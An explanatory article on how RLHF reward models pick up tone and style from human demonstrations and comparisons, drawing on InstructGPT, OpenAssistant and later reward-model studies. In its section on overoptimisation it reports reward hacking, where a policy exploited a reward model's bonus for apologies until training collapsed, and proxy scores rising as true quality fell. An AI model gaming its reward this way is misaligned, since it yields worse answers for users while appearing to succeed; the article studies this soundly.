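# Using human-written demonstration answers to teach a reward model tone and style preferences

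## Reward models, demonstrations and comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers it predicts people would prefer. Chatbot developers use it to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

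A reward model's score reflects manners as well as content. If the model scores courteous answers higher than curt ones, training will make the policy more courteous, whether or not anyone wrote a rule about courtesy. Developers also pay people to write demonstrations, which are whole answers that show how the policy should respond to a prompt. The best-known version of the procedure leaves demonstrations out of the reward model's training data, so it isn't obvious how they could change what the model scores highly, even though they seem a natural place to teach good manners.

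### One complaint, three steps

That version is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) still start from the same three steps in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. To see what each step does, suppose a customer writes to a company's chatbot, "You charged me twice for a subscription I cancelled in March. This is the third time I've written. Is anyone there actually competent?"

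Demonstrations come first. A hired annotator reads the complaint and writes the reply that the policy ought to give, say: "I'm sorry about the double charge, and sorry that you've had to write three times. I've asked our billing team to refund the second payment." Training then raises the probability that the policy gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of that reply. This is supervised fine-tuning. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is a sum over the tokens of the demonstration:

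loss = − Σ log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

where π is the policy's probability. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the fine-tuned policy writes several replies to the same complaint, and an annotator ranks them without writing anything. Suppose reply A apologises and promises to look into the refund, while reply B explains the refund procedure correctly but opens with "As our terms make clear". The annotator ranks A above B. A is then the chosen answer, B is the rejected answer, and the judgement is a comparison. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

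The reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, which rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward model's score. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 1/1.45, or 69%. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator picked B, which the model gave a probability of 31%, the loss is 1.17. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, with larger changes when the model gave the chosen answer a lower probability.

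This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Anything else that adds equally to both scores also cancels out. If A and B are equally polite, and politeness is worth the same amount in each, the reward model learns nothing about politeness from that pair.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes fresh replies (InstructGPT used about 31,000 customer prompts here, with no human answers attached), the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that scored well. Left alone, this would chase the score anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

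reward = r(prompt, answer) − β × log( π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt) )

In this expression, π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty; InstructGPT used 0.02. Suppose reinforcement learning has made each token of a 60-token apology about 1.4 times as likely as it was under π₀. The logarithm for the whole answer is then about 20, so the penalty is 0.4, and if the reply's score is 1.2, the reward after the penalty is 0.8. Because demonstrations shaped π₀, they also influence the policy through the penalty, which pulls it back towards π₀, but this does not change the reward model's scores.

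### High scores and worse answers

The penalty exists because a reward model is only an estimate of what people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimises too far against that estimate. Human judgements cost too much for an experiment of that size, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

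Supervised fine-tuning carries less of this risk because it trains on a fixed set of human answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that in RLHF the policy learns from its own current answers. These can drift into kinds of text on which nobody checked the reward model.

Huang and colleagues report that their reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which earned the inflated reward, until the reinforcement learning run collapsed. This is a single example, with no count of how often such failures happen, but it specifically concerns tone. Annotators are right to rank an apologetic reply above a brusque one, but problems start when the reward model turns that preference into a general bonus for apologizing.

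It is unclear how much the KL penalty helps. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. An imperfect reward model also does not always make the gold score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors matter when they favour something the policy can easily produce more of, such as apologies.

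Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive and test a rule under which the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget (how far the policy may move from its reference) and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the gain by about 12% under this rule. This is one reason to ask whether demonstrations could also help train the reward model.

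### One good answer, or the better of two

A demonstration shows one good answer, while a comparison records only which of two answers an annotator judged better, so both may be bad. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that all the answers may be wrong. For example, if both replies to an angry customer were rude, the annotator would still pick the less rude one.

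The demonstration contains far more text, but it does not mark which parts matter. The annotator's reply above has two apologies, three contractions, a promise about a refund, and no reproach to the customer for the insult. Perhaps the annotator thought hard about leaving out the reproach and typed the contractions from habit. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole reply without distinguishing between the two. A comparison yields only one verdict, but the differences between the replies narrow down the reason for it. If the only difference is that one reply scolds the customer, the verdict is about the scolding. Few real pairs differ in only one way, which is part of why developers need thousands of them.

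Comparisons are also easier to collect than demonstrations. Lambert notes that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores for quality, and asked them to pick the best of four texts instead.

Their experiment is also good evidence that comparisons alone can teach a style, without any written demonstrations of it. The model had to continue book excerpts in a way that was either positive in sentiment or vividly descriptive. After it was trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices instead made no clear difference.

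So a reward model can learn a simple style without demonstrations, which leaves open what demonstrations add. A cheerful 24-token continuation is a much coarser target than a reply that takes an insult calmly without grovelling. Even on the coarser target, people often disagreed. When the researchers chose the best of four texts, for sentiment and for one of the summarisation tasks, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

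### How a demonstration could reach the reward model

InstructGPT's pipeline used human-written demonstrations to train the policy and rankings of model-written answers to train the reward model. An annotator's own reply to an angry customer, for example, would not have been among the ranked answers.

Ouyang and colleagues did use the demonstrations in one calculation on the reward model. Before reinforcement learning they shifted all its scores by a constant so that the demonstrations averaged zero. If the demonstrations had averaged 2.3, every score would have gone down by 2.3. Since only gaps between scores express a preference, the shift changed no preference, about tone or anything else. Anyone who claims that demonstrations teach a reward model tone therefore has to name the route by which they do it. There are three candidates:

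- Indirect influence: demonstrations shape the policy, the policy writes the answers that annotators compare, and the reward model may itself start from the fine-tuned policy's weights.
- Pairing with a model's answer: a developer puts the demonstration into a comparison as the chosen answer, with an answer from the policy as the rejected one.
- Inferring a reward: an algorithm searches for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be close to the best possible behaviour, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning and the subject of a survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

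Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of these contributes to the chatbots people use. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

### Tone, slurs and explicit content

Tone is how an answer addresses its reader, including its courtesy, warmth and formality, and whether it judges the person who asked. Two answers can give the same information in different tones, as in "Your refund will arrive on Friday" and "You'll get your money on Friday, so stop writing". A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. Explicit content is text that openly describes sex or violence.

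Whether any of these is acceptable depends on the setting. Ouyang and colleagues wrote sample prompts to resemble real requests. In one, a "very friendly" assistant talks to a user who wants to cancel a subscription. In another, a chatbot named Marv answers questions reluctantly and with sarcasm, so a warm, patient reply would be wrong. A reply to the double-charged customer should not contain a slur, but a moderator who asks what a slur in a reported message means needs an answer that mentions it. The same researchers note that toxic text can be useful for training a classifier to detect toxicity. Their instructions to annotators ruled out sexual and violent content only "if it's not asked for".

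Early in the project, they also had annotators mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped this because it took too much guesswork about where the text would end up. They switched to narrower questions about whether an answer contained sexual content, denigrated a protected class, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The question about the customer assistant suits the billing complaint well, but annotators answering it for Marv's replies would have to mark them down for doing exactly what the user asked.

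A reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so it can in principle learn that sarcasm suits Marv but not a billing desk. It needs data from both settings, and InstructGPT's data contained little sensitive material. Annotators marked 6.9% of the training prompts for comparisons as sensitive, and 0.9% of those for demonstrations. If the 0.9% rate held across the whole demonstration set, only about 115 of its prompts were sensitive.

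## What annotators are asked to write and whose norms it carries

InstructGPT's hundred or so sensitive demonstrations matter more than their number suggests, because an answer shows a writer's choice of tone only when the prompt requires one. A stiff writer and a friendly one will give nearly the same answer when asked how many pounds are in a kilogram. But when the prompt is an insult, a sexual request or a question about a slur, they have to decide how to treat the person who sent it. When many writers make similar decisions, their answers share a norm of tone, which a model can learn in training even if nobody wrote it out in full.

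Developers choose the prompts, draft the guidelines, screen the writers, and collect and review the answers. A decision at any of these stages can change which norms of tone and style end up in the data.

### Prompts and guidelines

Annotators wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 demonstration prompts in InstructGPT's training set, and OpenAI's customers wrote the other 1,430, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Customers wrote 80% of the prompts used for comparisons. People paid to invent tasks for an assistant have little reason to swear at it, which may be why sensitive prompts were much rarer among the demonstrations. The answers were also short. The median demonstration for an annotator-written prompt was 18 tokens long, which leaves little room for both a correct answer and an apology.

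OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected and published conversations for training chatbots, was more deliberate about this. In its guidelines, it told prompt writers to vary how polite they were. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) gives the aim for replies as "polite, helpful, concise, friendly, and safety-aware". Volunteers who wrote as the assistant had to stay polite even when the user did not, and to sound friendly unless the user asked for something else.

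These rules forbid answering an insult with an insult, but they still leave a lot to the writer. Suppose a user writes, "You idiot machine, I said vegetarian and you put fish sauce in it. Dinner's half made." Here are three answers that a conscientious person might write:

| Tone | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Fish sauce is not vegetarian, and I apologise for the error. Please replace it with an equal amount of soy sauce." | An insult needs no comment, and keeping some distance is respectful. |
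| Warm | "Oh no, I'm so sorry! That's the last thing you need with dinner half made. Swap in the same amount of soy sauce and you're back on track." | The user is upset, so sympathy comes before the fix. |
| Blunt | "You're right, fish sauce isn't vegetarian. Use the same amount of soy sauce." | The user is in a hurry, and sympathy would waste their time. |

The formal, warm and blunt answers all admit the mistake, fix it and let the insult pass, so training on them would teach those habits consistently. They differ in whether they apologise, how much feeling they show and how long they are. Supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of each would teach the policy to match their frequencies in the data, so it would tend to write each kind about a third of the time rather than a compromise between them. A developer who wants one manner throughout has to write a narrower guideline or hire writers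 who already share that manner.

### How OpenAI chose its writers

OpenAI did a good deal of the second. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and screened the candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive texts, and the researchers compared the flags with their own. "Sensitive" covered anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political material.
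- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 for the demonstrations, though they treated these as soft cutoffs. The grade bears most directly on tone. If the researchers had found a candidate's blunt answers to angry users merely adequate, that candidate would probably never have written a demonstration for the training set, so those hired already wrote in a tone the researchers approved of. Once hired, they could ask the researchers about borderline cases in a shared chat room.

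Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness came first on most tasks. The difference matters for crude or explicit requests, such as one for a filthy limerick. A writer had reason to supply the limerick under the training rules, but an evaluator might have marked it down.

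Contractors also answered yes/no questions about individual model outputs, though not about the demonstrations. Besides the questions about sexual content, protected classes and customer assistants, they recorded whether an output contained violence, gave harmful advice, expressed an opinion or expressed a moral judgement. The question about moral judgement comes closest to catching answers that lecture the user, and there was none specifically about rudeness or coldness. These labels were not used in the reward model's loss, and most of the categories came up too rarely to show a significant difference between models.

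One instruction about manner seems to have reached the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about what one doesn't know. They suspect that annotators therefore favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed the factors involved. It is plausible that a sensible instruction led to this habitual hedging, but the researchers did not test the explanation, and the reward model would have learned the preference from rankings, not demonstrations.

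### What OpenAssistant recorded

OpenAssistant kept a fuller record of tone. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to its 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 69,614 of which were assistant replies. Other volunteers then rated messages on five-point scales for quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, rudeness and violence. They marked hate speech and sexual content only as present or absent.

The guidelines described a rude message as dismissive or insulting, and said a polite one might use words like "please". They defined hate speech as prejudice towards a group protected by the law of Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country. Two volunteers in different countries could therefore apply the rule correctly to the same sentence and label it differently. The definition of sexual content covered requests as well as descriptions, so a user's message could receive the label regardless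 of how the assistant replied.

Human moderators reviewed messages that volunteers flagged for hate speech or sexual content. They could delete these messages, and the project left deleted messages out of the training data. This makes the demonstrations cleaner, but it also removes some of the bad answers that could have helped a reward model learn to recognise good ones by contrast.

Kilcher and colleagues also had volunteers rank the replies to a prompt and, unlike in InstructGPT, people had written most of those replies. Volunteers could therefore have ranked the formal, warm and blunt answers about fish sauce against one another. The guidelines put accuracy and helpfulness first in ranking, but the three answers are about equal on both, so the order would probably have depended on which tone the volunteers preferred. The project then combined several people's rankings using a voting method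 that prioritizes the preferences with the most support.

The number of volunteers makes the collection look more varied than it is. A small group of very active users wrote a large share of it, and some may have used automation to enter text, despite the project's efforts to stop this. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the contributors had a median age of 26 and were mostly men.

### Who writes demonstrations now

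In 2022, a developer who wanted good demonstrations had to pay people to write them. Lambert recalls in *Preference Data* that early post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, relied heavily on carefully written human answers. Besides providing preference data, people now mostly supply prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Lambert judges that synthetic text, which is written by models, has "largely won" for the answers used in fine-tuning, while the picture is more mixed for preference data. The usual method is distillation, in which a stronger model writes answers for training a weaker one. According to the Manning edition of his book, distillation has largely replaced human-written answers for fine-tuning.

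Cost and speed explain much of the change. Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data became good enough for post-training only once models of about GPT-4's quality existed. A person can also edit a model's draft, an option Ouyang and colleagues mentioned for future work, and some pipelines use other models as editors. All of this is one author's account of the field, and individual laboratories may work differently.

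If it is broadly right, it complicates the question of whose manners a demonstration shows. A model that writes demonstrations got its manners from earlier guidelines, writers and rankings, often at another company. A developer who distils its answers may end up with a chatbot that apologises constantly, although nobody on the project decided that it should. A hundred answers from one model to the complaint about fish sauce would probably also sound more alike than answers from a hundred people.

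### What to do when writers disagree

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the norms of the contractors, of the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions, and of the customers whose prompts they used. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the researchers had only one annotator label most comparisons, so the data usually doesn't show where two people would have disagreed.

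It made little difference which contractors' judgements a reward model learned from. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. But all of these contractors had passed the same screening. A separate group, hired without that screening, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened contractors did. That is reassuring, though choosing between those two models is a much coarser test than choosing between a formal apology and a warm one.

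How a developer should handle disagreement depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under evidence, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, they have a right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne writes mainly about people who judge answers, but the same question arises for people who write them.

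Suppose 100 people answer the complaint about fish sauce, and 55 answers are warm, 30 formal and 15 blunt. If the writers serve as an extension of the designers, who want a formal assistant, the designers should keep the 30 formal answers, treat the other 70 as errors and clarify the guideline. If the writers serve as evidence of what the community considers polite, the designers should preserve the 55–30–15 split as the finding, provided the writers resemble the community. If the writers have authority, the designers have agreed to follow the group's decision. A majority vote would then make the assistant warm, even though the designers would have preferred it formal.

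Disagreement about a slur may need different treatment. If only one writer in a hundred belongs to the group that a word demeans, that writer may recognise an insult the other 99 miss, and counting everyone's answers equally would lose that knowledge. Coyne makes a similar point about harm in general. When annotators supply evidence about facts, a wide range of experience matters more than matching the population's proportions.

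The annotators' role also affects how large a score gap the reward model should learn. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the warm answer to the blunt one. If the developer trains on every vote, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the warm answer scores about 0.85 higher, because log(0.7/0.3) is about 0.85. If the developer first reduces the votes to a majority verdict, the warm answer wins in every training example, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A mild preference in the population can then become a strong one in the reward model. Coyne accepts a single verdict when annotators stand in for the designers, since their disagreements are then noise, but recommends keeping the proportions when the aim is to measure a community's standards.

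By these criteria, Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension. The researchers selected people who agreed with them and graded candidates' demonstrations by their own judgment. Coyne also finds some confusion in the set-up. The researchers asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood, which suggests that they wanted outside evidence, and this is hard to reconcile with filtering for agreement. They also told annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying whether to go by company policy, the annotators' own views or most people's.

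Coyne favours extension for style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. He thinks whether an answer is offensive, or its tone culturally appropriate, should depend on evidence of community standards. This seems sensible for ratings, where a developer can ask separate people separate questions, as Coyne recommends. It is harder to apply to demonstrations, because whoever writes the answer settles both matters at once. For example, "Oh no, I'm so sorry!" expresses a company's chosen voice but may also strike some readers as flippant.

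### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Results from *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) suggest that it is risky to infer a reward model's norms from a description of its annotators. Yang tested seven open reward models on survey questions by scoring each possible answer and converting the scores into percentages. With two choices, the conversion is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. Yang then compared these percentages with how people had answered, using a measure that runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

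On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their feedback on them, the reward models' match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. However, a reward model could match well without favouring any opinion, because if its scores barely differed, its percentages would be almost even and could be close to those of a divided public.

The order in which the models matched different groups is more informative. On 493 questions from American opinion surveys, Yang ranked 60 demographic groups by how closely each model matched them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models agreed most about income groups, at 0.91, and hardly at all about citizens and non-citizens, at 0.05. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. That description does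 not fit OpenAssistant's young, mostly male volunteers well, although three of the seven models came from that project. This may be partly because reward models usually start from language models that have already absorbed opinions from a vast amount of other text.

Yang's study covers reward models in general, not specifically those trained on demonstrations. It measures opinions on social and political questions rather than preferences about tone, and a reward model whose scores match a group's opinions on immigration may not reflect that group's idea of a polite reply. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024.

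Yang also tried to change the models' opinions by adding a description of a particular group to the prompt, for instance by telling the model to answer as a member of it. The effect sizes were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the group better without the description. A developer who wants a reward model to apply another community's standards of courtesy therefore can't rely on adding a description to the prompt, and may have to collect new training data from that community.

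## How demonstrations reach the reward model indirectly

Human-written demonstrations may affect a reward model's scores even if the reward model never sees them. Developers train the policy on the demonstrations. The policy often provides the reward model's starting weights, and it also writes the answers that annotators compare. Some developers also train the reward model to imitate good answers while it learns to rank answers.

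### Starting from the fine-tuned policy

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach one that returns a single number:

r(prompt, answer) = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the answer, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The rest of the network starts with the weights it had as a language model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a reproduction of an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. Its reward model started from the policy fine-tuned on human summaries, with small random numbers for w.

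Suppose fine-tuning has taught a policy to answer complaints courteously. The policy predicts the next word of a courteous reply better if its hidden state h encodes how courteous the reply has been so far. Say one number in h is 0.9 for the apologetic reply to the double-charged customer and 0.1 for the reply that opens with "As our terms make clear". If the random starting weight on that number is 0.05, courtesy adds only 0.04 to the gap between the two replies' scores. Training on comparisons that favour courteous replies can raise the weight to 1, which increases the gap to 0.8, and the network doesn't have to learn to detect courtesy from scratch.

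The random weight could just as well have been −0.05. On this account, the reward model inherits an ability to tell courteous text from curt text, but it still has to learn from the comparisons which to prefer.

InstructGPT is a weaker example of this than it first appears, because the demonstrations didn't reach the final reward model through its starting weights. Ouyang and colleagues describe a reward model that starts from the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, but they explain in an appendix that the final one started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly for question answering and reading comprehension. They give "historical reasons" for this and report similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the fine-tuned policy. The starting model therefore seems to have made little difference overall, though they don't report whether it affected tone.

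### What reward models inherit

Other researchers have found that the model a reward model is built from clearly affects its scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten open reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For models built on Google's Gemma, the ten top-scoring words included an average of five about relationships, such as "Love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. For models built on Meta's Llama, they included an average of 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about individual achievement or freedom, such as "Freedom".

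To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Gemma and Llama models after 100,000.

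Christian and colleagues found the same difference between Gemma and Llama before either was instruction-tuned, so it can't have originated in demonstrations. They also remark that RLHF handles style and tone well, while values from pretraining persist. If so, comparisons may overwrite an inherited tone more easily than an inherited preference for freedom, but their experiments didn't test this.

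Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of later training in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which reward models mostly have to pick the one good answer out of four. They trained reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different stages of one family of models. The best average score rose from 64.9 with raw Llama as the starting point to 68.2 with Tulu 8B SFT, a version of Llama that had been through supervised fine-tuning. The safety score rose from 82.7 to 89.8, while mathematics fell from 61.2 to 57.9. The safety questions test whether a reward model favours refusing or complying in the right places, not whether the refusal is courteous.

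Fine-tuning doesn't always help, though. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared reward models built on LLaMA and on Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 answers written by GPT-3. The Alpaca-based model did worse on every test set. They suggest that Alpaca had overfitted to GPT-3's answers, and that this made preferences harder to learn.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether reward models favour text from the language models they were built from. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had each reward model rank them. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This was true regardless of which preference data they had been trained on.

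The comparison between Tulu and Llama Instruct is the most relevant to demonstrations. At the 8B size, both descend from the same raw Llama model and differ only in their later training. Even so, reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama Instruct did. The later training, which includes supervised fine-tuning, presumably accounts for that difference. But some of the Tulu models were also trained on preferences, and the ranking doesn't show whether tone, formatting or content was responsible.

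Developers have a reason to build the reward model from the same model family as the policy. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy against reward models built on Llama Instruct, the policy averaged between 54.5 and 56.4 on nine tasks, barely above its starting average of 54.1. Reasonably good reward models built on Tulu raised the average to about 60, even though they scored lower on the benchmark.

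### Model style and other persistent biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured reward models' sensitivity to style more directly. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with a panel of others. For example, an answer much more probable under Qwen than under the others counts as Qwen-like. They then correlated this measure with the scores from five reward models.

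The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had stronger ones, between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction, for particular language models. A correlation of 0.4 would account for about 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers. "Style" here means whatever makes a text typical of one model, which could include frequent apologies or heavy use of bullet points.

Three of the five reward models came from the same developer and training pipeline but had different base models. Fein and colleagues tested them on questions the models could answer correctly, after adding a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama favoured the wrong answer 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the one built on a Qwen of the same size. The base model evidently still had an influence despite the shared training data.

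When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing these over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that InstructGPT's reward model favored hedging, so reward models can evidently favor either a hedged or a confident tone.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias with a simple fix. They estimated the direction in the hidden state that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed that component of h before the last layer computed the score. The same method helped with biases about length and the order of answer options. They consider agreement with the user and sensitivity to model style too entangled with other signals for this fix. An inherited manner may therefore be harder to remove than in the earlier example, where a single number represents courtesy.

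These studies show that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. The claim that they inherit tone from human demonstrations is mostly an inference, because none of the studies tested it directly. To do so, researchers would fine-tune two copies of one language model, one on courteous demonstrations and one on blunt ones with the same content. They would then train a reward model from each copy on identical comparisons and have both reward models score the same courteous and blunt answers.

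### Adding an imitation loss

Some recipes keep the language model's original last layer next to the new one, so that the same network can both score answers and predict tokens. They then train it on two losses at once:

loss = ranking loss + μ × imitation loss

The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. The imitation loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, weighted by μ. Cheng and colleagues take this combination from Askell and colleagues (2021), who found that it helped reward models transfer to new preferences. In their version, the imitation loss also covers the prompt tokens.

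Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one, which gives a ranking loss of about 0.37. If the answer has 60 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the imitation loss is 60 × 0.69, or about 42. With μ at 0.01, the imitation loss adds 0.42 to the total, slightly more than the ranking loss, but with μ at 1 it would far exceed the ranking loss.

The imitation loss changes the layers that both outputs share, so that the hidden state becomes better at predicting text like the chosen answers. It does not directly train the model to score those answers higher. But if the answers are courteous, the hidden state may track courtesy more closely, and the ranking loss can then use that information.

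Cheng and colleagues tried this on preferences similar to tone preferences. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as a practitioner in each of four fields: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. For each field, they treated the answer written for it as better than the other three. The answers differed in both vocabulary and readability. Adding the imitation loss while training a reward model on one field's preferences helped the model keep its accuracy on general preferences.

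That benefits the reward model's memory more than its grasp of tone and style, and the text it imitated came from ChatGPT. In a pipeline like InstructGPT's, the chosen answers would come from a policy trained on human demonstrations, so the reward model would imitate those demonstrations indirectly.

Keeping the language model's last layer may also preserve unwanted biases. Christian and colleagues examined reward models that keep this layer and add a term to protect the network's ability to generate text. The gap between Gemma and Llama was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons. The researchers think the design might be responsible, but say more targeted experiments are needed to find out.

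### Why setting the average to zero teaches nothing

InstructGPT's shift of the scores, which set the demonstrations' average to zero, changed no preference, because the constant c cancels out of the gap between any two scores:

(r(A) − c) − (r(B) − c) = r(A) − r(B)

The shift doesn't change which policy reinforcement learning should find, either. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

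π*(answer | prompt) = π₀(answer | prompt) × exp(r(prompt, answer) / β) / Z

Here π₀ and β have the same meaning as in the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting c from every score multiplies both Z and each answer's term by exp(−c/β), so the factors cancel and every answer's probability stays the same.

This works because InstructGPT's reward model gives one score per answer. If a developer subtracted c for every token instead, long answers would lose more points than short ones, and the policy would learn to write shorter answers.

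The zero point would also matter if a developer used it as a threshold, for instance by discarding every answer with a negative score. An answer would then be kept only if it scored at least as high as the demonstrations do on average. But the reward model would still rank answers as before, so it would learn nothing about tone from this.

### When the policy is already polite

The fine-tuned policy also writes the answers that annotators compare. In InstructGPT, most comparisons used answers from policies that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, and some used answers from policies that had also gone through reinforcement learning. If the demonstrations work well, nearly all of these answers will be polite, so annotators will have few rude answers to mark down.

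Suppose annotators rank four answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 198,000 pairs, and that each answer has the same independent chance of being rude. Only pairs with one rude and one polite answer directly show the reward model which of the two people prefer:

| Share of answers that are rude | Share of pairs with one rude and one polite answer | Number of such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | about 63,000 |
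| 1% | 2% | about 3,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 40 |

In all the other pairs, politeness is roughly equal and cancels out of the loss. If a reward model's score is quality plus k times politeness, and every answer is equally polite, the loss is the same whether k is 2, 0 or −1. A slur that never appears in the compared answers gets no direct penalty. The score for a rude answer then depends on the starting weights and on what the model extrapolates from milder differences, such as a preference for an apology over "As our terms make clear".

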